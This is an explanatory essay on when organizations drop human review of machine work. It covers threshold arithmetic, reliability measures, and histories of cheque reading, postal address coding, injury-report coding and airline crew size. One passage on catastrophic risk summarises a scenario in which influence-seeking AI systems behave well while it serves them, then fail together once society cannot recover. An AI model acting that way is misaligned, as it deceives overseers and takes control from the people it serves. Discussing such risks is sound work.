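# When organizations stop checking the work of machines: reliability and the removal of human review

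## What it means to remove the human, and how reliability is measured

Human review of automated work means that a person checks what a machine produces, or stands ready to take over from it. In AI policy this is called "human in the loop". Banks, airlines, hospitals and public agencies have relied on it while a machine was new to a task. Review takes time and money, and many organizations drop it once the machine has worked well for long enough. How well and for how long can be answered fairly exactly in theory but much less exactly in practice, partly because having a reviewer does not guarantee reliable review, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

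### From full control to none

A small firm, for example, receives a few hundred bills a month from its suppliers. Under full human control, a clerk reads each bill, types in the amount and pays it. The firm then buys a program that reads the bills and prepares the payments. For the first months, the clerk approves every payment before any money leaves the account, which is called prior review. If the clerk notices an error at this point, fixing it takes a minute of retyping.

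Later the firm lets the program pay at once, and on Fridays the clerk goes through everything it paid that week. Retrospective review of every case can be as careful as prior review, but the money has already gone, and the firm has to ask for any overpayment back. Suppliers usually return it, but a dose of medicine can't be taken back once a patient has had it, so moving from prior to retrospective review matters far more in some trades than in others.

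The next way to reduce checking is to check only a sample, say one payment in twenty. Factories have long faced the same choice. An inspection manual from Western Electric, the American maker of telephone equipment, compares "100%" inspection, in which every unit is inspected, with sampling inspection, and describes sampling as usually more economical. A clerk who checks one payment in twenty leaves about nineteen in twenty errors uncorrected, so the sample mainly gives the firm an estimate of how often the program makes errors.

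With escalation only, the clerk sees just the bills that the program flags as uncertain, perhaps because of a smudged total or an unknown supplier. The program handles the rest alone. This arrangement, known as selective automation, depends on the program flagging the bills it misreads, since no one checks a bill that it misreads with high confidence. Without any review, the firm learns of errors from supplier complaints and its bank statement.

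In practice, organizations skip stages and combine them, for example by sampling the payments that the program did not escalate. They can also stay at prior review in name only. If a clerk clicks "approve" three hundred times without reading, the firm has nominal review, which provides almost no actual control.

### Peak skill, reliability and the errors nobody sees

Suppose the program once read a handwritten, coffee-stained bill that the clerk could not read. This shows its peak skill, the hardest task it can do at least sometimes. Reliability is how often, and how consistently, it gets bills right over months of repeated and varied use. Peak skill and reliability can differ widely. If the program reads a certain kind of difficult bill correctly in nine out of ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, which is enough for a demonstration, is 99.999%.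 A firm that pays bills all year needs every one read correctly, and the program's chance of getting all five right is 59%.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They find that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. They took their measures from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. One measure is consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. To calculate it, they run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on that task, and average over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0.

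This measure can distinguish between programs with the same average error rate. Suppose two programs each get 90% of bills right. One fails on every bill from the same tenth of the suppliers and never on the others, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 10% chance of failing on any bill, so its consistency is (0.8)², or 0.64. The firm can use the consistent program by sending those suppliers' bills to the clerk, but with the erratic one it can't know which bills to set aside. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable on its own.

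An average error rate ignores severity, because it counts a payment that is one cent short and a $40,000 payment to a fraudster as one error each. Failure visibility also matters, meaning how soon and how reliably someone who can correct an error notices it. If the program underpays a supplier, the supplier telephones within the week, but a supplier it overpays may say nothing, and the firm's records will look clean. An organization that counts complaints will therefore detect the underpayments but miss most of the overpayments, and may think the program is better than it is.

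### The removal threshold

Whether to keep the clerk is, to begin with, a matter of arithmetic. Let e be the program's error rate, L the loss from an error that goes through, d the share of errors that the clerk catches, and c the cost of reviewing one bill. Without review the firm expects to lose e·L on each bill. With review it still loses e·(1 − d)·L through the errors that the clerk misses, and it pays c on top. The difference is e·d·L − c, so review pays while e·d·L exceeds c. The error rate at which the two are equal is the removal threshold:

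e* = c / (d·L)

Suppose a check costs $2, an error costs $500 and the clerk catches 80% of errors. The threshold error rate is 2 / (0.8 × 500), or 0.5%. At that rate, 100,000 bills contain 500 errors. The clerk catches 400 of them and saves the firm $200,000, which is what the 100,000 checks cost. If the program's error rate falls any lower, the firm saves money by letting the clerk go.

The idea is older than AI. W. Edwards Deming, a leading figure in industrial quality control, gave manufacturers a similar rule in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). As quoted on Michel Baudin's blog (2017), the rule is to inspect everything if the share of defective parts is above the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and to inspect nothing if it is below. Deming rejected inspecting only some of the pieces and called acceptance sampling a waste of money. The algebra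 supports him on cost. If the clerk checks a random half of the bills, the cost and the savings both halve, so this is never cheaper than the better of checking all the bills or none. But applying the rule requires a value for e, and once full inspection has ended, sampling is one of the few ways to keep that value current.

Deming's rule also rests on conditions that offices rarely meet. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists them, and one is that a defective part always makes the finished product fail its final test. Every defect is therefore found eventually, and the only question is whether to find it early or late. A wrongly paid bill goes through no final test, so the error may never be found.

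With escalation, it can be worth checking some bills even when it isn't worth checking the rest, because the clerk does not receive a random selection. Suppose that 10,000 bills contain 50 errors, the 0.5% rate from the example, and that the program flags 500 bills as doubtful, with 40 of the errors among them. Checking all 10,000 bills would only break even. Checking the flagged bills costs $1,000 and saves $16,000, while checking the other 9,500 costs $19,000 and saves $4,000. An organization therefore has good reason to keep people on the doubtful cases long after they have stopped checking the rest, provided that the program's confidence distinguishes its correct results from its errors.

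If the clerk grows careless and catches only 20% of errors, the threshold rises to 2 / (0.2 × 500), or 2%. This is four times as high as before, so a worse reviewer makes it rational to drop review sooner, while the program is still making more errors. With a program that errs on 1% of bills, the careless clerk saves $1 per bill and costs $2, so a manager who looks only at the accounts will end the review. A careful clerk would have saved $4 per bill, but the manager can't tell from the accounts alone whether to remove the check or repair it.

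The variables e and d also do not move independently. *Flow-by-Flow*, a 2026 paper on governing AI output, cites evidence that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so reviewers can get worse at catching errors as the machine improves. Pay does not easily solve this. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if reviewers' pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of getting any effort from them grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. When almost every output is right anyway, a lazy reviewer's results look much like a diligent one's. Suppose the program improves from 5% errors to 1% while the clerk slips from catching 80% of them to catching 20%. The value of a check falls from $20 to $1, a factor of twenty. The program's improvement accounts for a factor of five, and the clerk's decline accounts for the remaining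 factor of four.

The threshold depends on whose losses L includes. If the firm's mistakes mainly hurt its suppliers, who are paid late and run up overdraft fees, the firm may bear only $50 of each $500 loss. With the careful clerk, its threshold is then 2 / (0.8 × 50), or 5%, while the threshold for the firm and its suppliers together is still 0.5%. If the error rate is between 0.5% and 5%, the firm saves money by removing the clerk, but its suppliers lose more than it saves. With the careless clerk and the same $50 loss, the firm's threshold rises to 20%.

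In practice d is partly a choice, since a reviewer can look for a minute or for an hour. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a check as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up an error than the last. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute of later work. If a hidden error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to undo downstream, checking is not worthwhile at all when the error rate is below 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. In this model, as the AI improves towards that rate, the reviewer checks less and the share of outputs that go out wrong stays at 0.85%.

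Lijo also ran a small experiment with an AI model as the reviewer of short financial briefs. The instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes and an escaped error as 600 minutes, so checking saves time on average only when the error rate is above 4.5%. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews at 2%, and checked everything in every review at 10% and above. Lijo then told it that the rate was 3% when it was 30%. The reviewer made no checks in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure went out in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The experiment used one model with the time values written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence about people, but it does show how completely the rule depends on a correct belief about e.

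### What the formula leaves out

Reviewers also change correct outputs to wrong ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites studies in which unstructured human review of a stronger system made the results worse. Suppose the careful clerk at the bill-paying firm wrongly changes one correct payment in 200, each time at the same $500 loss. That costs about $2.50 per bill, more than the review itself, and raises the removal threshold from 0.5% to about 1.1%. The same paper recommends planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers find. Few organizations can measure d without a test like this, which could also count wrong overrides among the outputs known to be correct.

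Rare catastrophes have the opposite effect. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most failures of AI agents as benign and a few as catastrophic. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 errors cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million. L, the average cost of an error, is then about $1,100, and the threshold with the careful clerk is 0.23%. But a firm that has seen only a few hundred errors has probably not had a $1 million one yet. It will estimate L at $100 and set the threshold at 2.5%, eleven times too high. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety violations from their overall reliability score for much the same reason, because averaging would hide them.

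Errors can also cost more when they arrive together. Five hundred errors spread over a year come to about two per working day, and the firm can correct them as they appear. Five hundred errors on the morning after a software update could leave it unable to pay wages. If each error is assumed to cost $500, the expected loss per bill is the same in both cases, which hides this difference. Software errors can arrive together because every copy of a program makes the same mistake, whereas several clerks tend to make different ones. Volume matters as well, because the threshold is an error rate and the total harm depends on the number of errors. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate while AI helps applicants file three times as many applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

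### How much a clean record proves

All of this assumes that the organization knows the error rate, e. Usually it has only a run of cases and a count of errors, and it is tempted to stop checking when that count is zero. If errors are independent, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for e gives about 3/n. This is the rule of three: n cases without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/n. After 250 bills without an error, the firm can conclude at that confidence level only that the program errs on fewer than 1.2% of bills. To show that the error rate is below a threshold of 0.5%, the firm would need about 600 bills in a row without an error. If the firm bears only a tenth of the losses and its threshold is therefore 5%, it needs only about 60.

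Drug safety research has relied on the rule for decades, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators require it where trials have found no case of a suspected side effect. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated in advance that 1,250 patients without liver trouble would put the risk below 2.4 per 1,000. In Lijo's experiment, the AI that drafted the briefs made no natural errors in 140 of them, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at 2.1%, below the break-even rate of 4.5%. Lijo concludes that the firm in that scenario could have skipped review, but says that 140 overstates the sample size because the briefs drew on only 20 sets of company filings and were not really independent.

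Bills should count as "without an error" only if someone checked them properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers to ask how thorough the search for harm was when a trial reports zero events. If the clerk would notice only a share d of the errors, then n bills with no noticed errors put an upper bound of 3/(n·d) on the error rate. For the careless clerk, who catches one error in five, 250 apparently clean bills are consistent with an error rate of up to 6%. Low failure visibility therefore both lets errors through and makes the record on which the firm decides look better than it is. The record also covers only the kind of bills that were in it, and a new version of the program should start a new record.

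### Gradual loss of human influence

Some accounts of catastrophic risk from AI consider what happens when this kind of decision is repeated across a whole society. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well in large part because they need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over that work, they lose that need and much of the pressure to look after human interests. In their account, competition drives this process, and no AI system has to rebel for it to happen. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that give it up, states face a similar choice against rival states, and those who resist are eventually displaced. Paul Christiano (2019) described a related path in *What failure looks like*, in which institutions use AI to pursue what they can measure,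 such as profit or reported crime, until the measures no longer reflect what people wanted. He also describes a more violent ending, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well while it serves them, then fail together when society can no longer recover.

Neither account sets an error rate at which the handover happens. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will come to make better and faster decisions, and they say that pressure to adopt it will grow as it proves effective. In the short term, though, they attribute the incentive to AI's "perceived value", which an unreliable system can also have. They hold that society can drift away from human interests even while each system does exactly what its instructions specify, so very high reliability would not prevent the drift and would probably speed it up. In Christiano's account, the problem is that failures are hard to see. The measures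 look good while the thing measured gets worse, there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, and stopping small failures may also remove the medium-sized ones that would have served as a warning.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The removal threshold suggests that much of the handover could happen without it. Competition raises c, because a payment that waits for a clerk is slower than a rival's. Tired reviewers lower d, and losses that fall on outsiders lower L. Each of these raises the error rate at which an organization is willing to remove the reviewer, even if the machine never improves. Where errors are expensive, quickly noticed and charged to the organization that made them, the threshold stays low, and the machine must make few errors before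 the organization will stop checking its work.

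## Machines that read cheques, letters and injury reports

The firm in the last section did best when its clerk handled the doubtful bills and the program paid the rest. American banks, the US Postal Service and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics have all used this arrangement, called selective automation, on a very large scale. All three handed most of a reading task to machines that still made many errors.

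### How the cut-off works

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, such as a digit or a type of injury. It also gives each answer a confidence score, usually an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The organization chooses a cut-off, accepts answers that score above it, and sends the rest to a person.

Suppose a machine reads 1,000 cheques. It gives 800 of them a score of 99%, 150 a score of 90% and 50 a score of 60%. If the scores are accurate, these groups contain 8, 15 and 20 misread cheques, so 43 errors go through if nobody checks them. If clerks type in the amounts on cheques that score below a cut-off of 80%, they type in 50 amounts and 23 errors remain. With a cut-off of 95%, they type in 200 and 8 errors remain. Raising the cut-off from 80% to 95% therefore prevents one error for every ten extra amounts typed. To decide whether that is worthwhile,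 an organization can apply the removal-threshold calculation to this band of scores instead of to all the cheques.

All of this depends on how well the score separates misread cheques from correctly read ones. If the machine made the same 43 errors but gave every cheque the same score, the clerks would have to choose 200 at random to check, and about 34 errors would remain among the other 800.

Organizations have to track both the share of records a machine classifies and how accurately it classifies them. *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)*, from the Data Science Campus of the UK's statistics office (ONS), defines the match rate as the share of records that a method classifies with a score above the agreed threshold, and matched accuracy as the method's accuracy on those records. Lowering the threshold raises the match rate and normally lowers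 the matched accuracy.

### Cheques

Checking the amounts on cheques took banks a great deal of time and money. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) describes a machine that took over part of this work. The bank considered such a machine economic only if it could read half of all cheques with less than 1% error and leave the rest to human operators (50% correct, 49% rejected and 1% misread).

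In that notation, the 1% is a share of all cheques. The machine accepts 51 cheques in every 100 and misreads one of them, so about 2% of its unchecked readings are wrong. The minimum also gives a rough idea of what the bank thought an error cost. The machine saves 51 keyings for each cheque it misreads, so if a clerk would have read that cheque correctly, the machine can save money only if an error costs less than keying 51 cheques.

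To read a cheque, the machine finds the places where the amount might be, cuts the ink into possible characters, scores each character and picks the best-scoring string that forms a valid amount. Raw scores from different cheques are not comparable, so the system measures confidence by estimating how probable the best reading is, given the other valid readings of the same cheque. A scrawl that could be $1,700 or $7,700 gets a low confidence score even if both readings fit the ink well.

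On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and misread 1%. Its predecessor had read 68% of the same cheques correctly, rejected 31% and also misread 1%. The new system therefore cut the number of cheques left for clerks by nearly half, but did not lower the error rate. Since 1% of 646 is only six or seven cheques, the true error rate could have been anywhere from about 0.3% to 2%. The test also left out handwritten personal cheques, which are harder to read.

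NCR, a maker of banking equipment, built the system into its cheque readers. Several American banks used it from June 1996, and it read millions of cheques a day. If the 1% error rate held in service, the system misread the amounts on about 10,000 of every million cheques.

### Letters

When a postal sorting machine could not read an address, it sent an image to a remote encoding centre, where a clerk known as a keyer supplied the information for the bar code. The first centre opened in Salt Lake City in 1994 and was expected to last ten years. Within three years there were 55, and they processed 19 billion images in 1997, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016). The letter carriers' union, NALC, says there were at one time about 32,000 keyers. According to USPS (2024), the Postal Service's staff news site, the machines read fewer than half of the addresses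 that passed through them in the 1990s and read about 99% today.

The Postal Service began merging the centres in 1999. By 2009 it had closed 50 and was about to close three more (USPS, *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center*). Only the Salt Lake City centre has remained since 2014. It had more than 1,500 employees in 2015 (USPS, *Digital detectives*, 2015) and more than 730 in 2024 (USPS, *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone*). The centre still receives about 2.3 million images a day, roughly 4% of the 1997 volume. Its employees key in the worst handwriting, along with change-of-address and customs forms. Cheryl Robertson, a group leader there, says the target for a trained keyer is 7,150 keystrokes an hour.

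USPS credits both better machines and the steep fall in handwritten letters, which would have raised the share of readable addresses even if the machines had stayed the same. When the machines handle nearly all letters, a small rise in their share can greatly reduce the work left for people. They already handled 99% of letters in 2015, and the staff has halved since then. A rise from 98.8% to 99.4% would halve the images left for people, although both figures round to 99%.

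These percentages measure coverage, and a machine can still misread an address that counts as readable. LeCun and colleagues (1989) tested a digit reader on handwritten ZIP codes (American postcodes). It had a 1% error rate when it rejected about 9% of digits. If digits failed independently, the machine would accept all five digits of a basic ZIP code on about 62% of letters, and about 5% of those codes would contain a wrong digit. Digits on one envelope share the same handwriting, so in practice failures would be concentrated on fewer letters.

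### Injury reports

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects short descriptions of workplace injuries, about 300,000 a year in the 2010s. A typical one says that a sanitation worker slipped on a wet gym floor and broke an arm. To turn these into statistics, BLS gives each case six codes: the occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the source of the injury and any secondary source. There are about 800 possible codes for occupation and 1,400 for source. The first round of coding took an estimated 25,000 hours of labour a year, not counting checks for errors, according to *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* (Measure, 2014).

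People assigned every code until 2014. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) recounts that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first used its program only for review, then let it assign codes, beginning with about a quarter of occupations. BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* gives the shares since then. The last column is the simple average of the other six.

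| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part of body | Event | Source | Secondary source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2015 | 60 | 42 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 14 | 25 | 0 | 42 |
| 2017 | 77 | 70 | 68 | 46 | 46 | 0 | 51 |
| 2018 | 86 | 94 | 93 | 59 | 74 | 0 | 68 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 73 | 71 | 91 | 85 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 66 | 50 | 73 | 66 |
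| 2021 | 81 | 95 | 91 | 95 | 94 | 93 | 92 |
| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 94 | 92 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 81 | 84 | 79 | 81 |

Alexander Measure, a BLS economist who led much of this work, explains in his slides, *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, how to set the cut-off. A panel of experts settled the right codes for 1,000 cases. For every possible cut-off from 0 to 100%, the method keeps the machine's code where the score is above the cut-off, uses the human code elsewhere, and compares the mixture with the experts' codes. The best cut-off is the one that gives the highest overall quality, regardless of cost. The bank, by contrast, had fixed an error rate and asked how many cheques a machine could read within it. Measure also reports that the model's scores were close to its true chances of being right, which makes them useful for dividing cases between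 the machine and human coders.

Manual coding was less accurate than one might expect. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) compared three sets of codes for 1,000 old cases: the manual codes, which had already passed automated checks and several layers of human review; codes from the regression models then in use; and codes from a new neural network. Each set was scored against reference codes. To produce these, three experts in different regions coded each case without seeing the original codes, and experts in the national office settled the disagreements.

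| Code | Manual process, % correct | Regression model, % correct | Neural network, % correct | Machine-coded in 2016, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 75 |
| Nature | 80.4 | 88.3 | 91.1 | 70 |
| Part of body | 84.4 | 88.4 | 91.9 | 68 |
| Event | 52.4 | 61.3 | 69.8 | 14 |
| Source | 62.8 | 66.7 | 75.8 | 25 |
| Secondary source | 79.4 | no model | 85.0 | 0 |

By Measure's estimate, the neural network made 39% fewer errors than the manual process. He was testing his own agency's system, but the study's design is careful and the gaps are too large to be chance. It is less certain what counts as an error, because the regional experts agreed with one another only 70.4% of the time. They disagreed partly because some cases have no single right answer, such as a job title of "firefighter/paramedic", which fits two occupation codes. Both the network and the manual process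 also did worse on rare codes than their averages suggest. When every event code is weighted equally, the network scored 44 out of 100 and the manual process 32.

### Confidence against average accuracy

A cheque reader at the bank's minimum might have got barely half of all cheques right if it had had to answer every time. The bank was still willing to use it because the score separated the cheques it could read from the ones it couldn't. The Postal Service also relied on machines that read fewer than half of its addresses. *Confidence Prediction for Lexicon-Free OCR* (2018) gives the score similar importance in its test on a million images of dollar amounts, some of them unfit to read. It counts a misread only when a wrong answer, or any answer to an unfit image, comes with a high score.

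In 2016, BLS automated occupation codes the most, even though the regression models were less accurate on them (75%) than on nature and part of body codes (88%). The machine's margin over people doesn't explain the pattern either, since it was largest for event codes, at 9 points, and BLS let the machine assign only 14% of those. A confidence cut-off could explain it, because coverage then depends on how many individual cases score above the line, and a model can give very high scores to "registered nurse" while doing badly on vaguer job titles. BLS also introduced the code types one after another, so some of the difference may be due to caution. In these cases, confidence scores mattered at least as much as average accuracy when machines took over the first part of the work. Later gains in coverage came with better models, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

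The score is informative only for cases like those in the training data. In 2020, injury reports began to mention COVID-19. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports that it sent every case containing "covid" or "corona" to human coders, without waiting to see whether the model would give these cases low scores, and that the machine's share of all codes fell from 85% to 66%. Even occupation coding fell from 90% to 65%, though a nurse with COVID-19 has the same job title as any other nurse. After BLS added COVID-19 cases to the training data, the machine's share rose to 92%.

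In 2023 BLS adopted a new version of its injury classification. The share assigned by machine fell for all five injury codes but rose from 83% to 89% for occupation codes, which belong to a separate classification. Measure had warned in 2017 that a new classification could force a return to manual coding until there were enough new examples to train the machine.

### Why the handover was quiet

These organizations could hand work to the machine gradually, without deciding all at once to do without people. Each time they improved the model or moved the cut-off, another batch of cases shifted to the machine. A person still handled the rest, so no one had to trust the machine with the hardest cases.

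Individual errors also did little harm and could usually be corrected. A misread cheque cost the bank less than keying about fifty cheques by hand, a misrouted letter usually arrives late, and one wrong injury code has little effect among hundreds of thousands. The original cheque, envelope or injury report still exists after a misreading, so a person can read it again. Someone nearly always has a reason to complain about a misread cheque, because an amount that is too high hurts the payer and one that is too low hurts the payee. Nobody has a similar reason to complain about a wrong injury code. Measure advised BLS to move slowly, hold back a sample of cases and keep reassessing the machine against it.

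The change came slowly, but it was still hard on staff. When the Postal Service closed its centre in Glendale, it gave 13 months' notice and reassigned the 227 career employees, while the 500 part-time temporary workers got outplacement counselling. At BLS the coders stayed and moved to other work, such as chasing companies for missing answers and reviewing coded cases, according to Measure in Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019). BLS therefore still had people who could code when it took back about a fifth of the work in 2020.

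Errors that each do little harm can still add up if they all skew the results in the same direction. For the 2024 American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau made a planned change to its procedures for coding industries and occupations. Responses that should have been spread across several occupations ended up in a single leftover category, "Office and Administrative Support Workers, All Other". No single response would have looked alarming, and analysts found the fault by comparing two years of written answers. The Census Bureau's *Changes in the Occupation Estimates of Office and Administrative Support Workers* advises users to be careful when comparing the 2024 figure with earlier years.

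## The flight engineer and the second pilot

Airlines have cut the number of people in the cockpit, even though a crew may have only seconds to correct a fault. The first big American jets, the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8, carried a captain, a co-pilot and a flight engineer, who looked after the aircraft's systems. Airliners now fly with two pilots, and manufacturers have proposed flying with one, at least while cruising.

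### What the engineer did

The flight engineer's job began in repair work. According to *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981), Pan American began carrying a mechanic in 1933 to fix aircraft in flight or at remote landing places, and two years later gave the engineer his own station on its flying boats. Engineers also controlled engine power, tracked fuel use and ran the aircraft's systems from a separate panel. They could watch for other aircraft, handle messages, check the pilots' work and help if a pilot fell ill.

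Ground mechanics took over the repairs, and by 1947 the airlines were arguing that their domestic flights no longer needed an engineer at all. Douglas designed the DC-9, a smaller jet of the 1960s, with simpler systems. It put all the flight controls within reach of both pilots, and the gauges and warning lights where both could see them. On the DC-9-80, a later version, an autothrottle could set engine power in every phase of flight, and either of two identical computers could run the whole guidance system. Boeing designed the 757 and 767 to operate and monitor their own systems. In June 1981 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, chose an electronic collision-warning system for spotting other aircraft, but the system was still three or four years from production. The duties of checking a pilot's work and replacing a sick pilot went to the other pilot,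 not to a machine.

### A third seat by contract

In 1948, after a series of accidents, the US government required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft with a certified take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. Pilots and engineers had argued for a third crew member, and most manufacturers had opposed one. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a workload test, based on whether the crew has time to do everything the flight requires without unacceptable strain. The agency approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

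The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, did not accept this. In Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, George Jehn, formerly of Eastern Air Lines, recalls the union's policy that any new jet must have a three-person crew, however many engines it had. The third seat had also become a pilot's job after a federal board settled a dispute over it in the pilots' favour in 1961. McLucas and colleagues report that the FAA approved the 737 for two people, and that federal arbitrators then put a third in the cockpit at United Air Lines. The arbitrators expected that two would eventually be enough, but thought a third would make the aircraft safer while it was new. This chronology doesn't support Freeze's claim in *Aviation's Safeguard*, an article for ALPA's magazine, that Boeing itself required three people on the first 737s, partly because of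 the union's policy.

After that, airlines removed the third crew member from the 737 at different times. An arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to fly with two in 1971, because it flew in light traffic and fair weather. Frontier's pilots agreed to a crew of two in a 1976 contract. At Wien, an Alaskan airline, pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and a board appointed by President Carter settled the dispute in the company's favour in 1979. United kept three until 1981, according to Key.Aero. All of these airlines flew the same type of aircraft, with much the same equipment and failure rates, so the aircraft's reliability can't explain why the dates differ by up to ten years.

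The dispute became national when the FAA approved the DC-9-80 for two pilots in August 1980. According to Kraus's history of the FAA, *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations* (2023), ALPA began a campaign called Operation USA and threatened to stop work for a day in March 1981 unless the president appointed independent experts. An agreement averted the walkout, which was planned for 2 March (The Christian Science Monitor, *For the record (4)*). On 5 March, President Reagan appointed John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf of the Air Force, who had 120 days to complete their work.

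### The evidence in 1981

The Task Force first looked at accidents. The FAA and Boeing had both published figures in which two-person crews did better. When the Task Force applied the FAA's rules for excluding accidents unrelated to the crew, it dropped another 50 accidents and the difference was no longer significant. It then made its own count from 230 accidents to American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

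| Accidents, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747. McLucas and colleagues concluded that the record showed no safety advantage for either crew size, and from this they judged two-person crews "at least as safe", which is a stronger claim. The rates and totals imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been about 0.5 to 1.4 times the rate for three-person crews.

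Other records were mixed. In a voluntary reporting scheme, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. Three-person crews reported more near-collisions, 25 per million departures compared with 15 for two-person crews. When a three-person crew saw the other aircraft in time to take evasive action, the third member had seen it first in 37% of cases, slightly more than an equal one-third share. The Task Force gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them and they did not record crew size directly.

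It also cited a National Transportation Safety Board study of approach and landing accidents. Twelve of the accidents involved three-person crews, and in only two of those had the third member warned the pilot of a deviation. Because the study covered only accidents, it left out every flight on which a warning prevented one, so it can't show how often such warnings worked.

The workload evidence came mainly from Douglas and the FAA. Douglas had listed the tasks in each phase of flight and how long they took, which measures physical effort but not mental strain. The flight tests took more than 1,000 hours, and FAA staff took part in about 40% of them. In one part, crews flew the DC-9-80 for three days at a time on a schedule like an airline's, through busy airspace, with failed equipment and a simulated collapse of one pilot. Every evaluator judged that two pilots were enough. ALPA replied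 that the pilots had made numerous errors even though their workload was supposedly low, and asked for simulator trials comparing crews of two and three. The Task Force refused because it thought training, experience and cockpit design would affect the results too much for any practical experiment to isolate the effect of crew size.

Reliability affected the decision indirectly. The FAA treated it as a separate requirement that backup systems had to meet whatever the crew size, and the Task Force agreed. Boeing expected the electronic instruments on the 757 and 767 to run for 1,500 hours between failures, compared with 1,200 for the older type on the 747. A failure every 1,500 hours is far too frequent for anything on which a flight depends, so manufacturers duplicate critical equipment. If two such units fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in 2.25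 million, and for three units it is about one in 3.4 billion. This argument is weaker for software, because identical programs can fail together. It also does not hold if an airline sends out an aircraft with the backup already broken, as the rules sometimes allow.

The Task Force decided unanimously that the DC-9-80 was safe with two pilots and that a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". For the 757 and 767, which had not yet flown, it said only that two could "potentially" be enough, subject to certification. It wanted relief crews on flights longer than about eight hours. It also asked the FAA to hire software specialists, bring airline pilots into its test teams, improve how pilots rate workload, and test combinations of broken equipment before deciding on crew size.

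As late as July 1981, Boeing still planned to equip the first 767s for a crew of three and certify that version in July 1982, with a two-person version to follow in February 1983. Eastern, the first customer for the 757, had agreed under union pressure to keep the third seat on that aircraft too. The Task Force's answer removed the safety argument for a third crew member on either aircraft, and two pilots are now the norm on airliners of every size.

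### Proposals to fly with one pilot

On a two-pilot flight, one pilot flies while the other monitors the aircraft and the first pilot's actions, talks to air traffic control and runs the checklists. They swap roles from flight to flight, which helps both keep their manual flying skills. Long flights carry extra pilots so that two can be at the controls while others rest.

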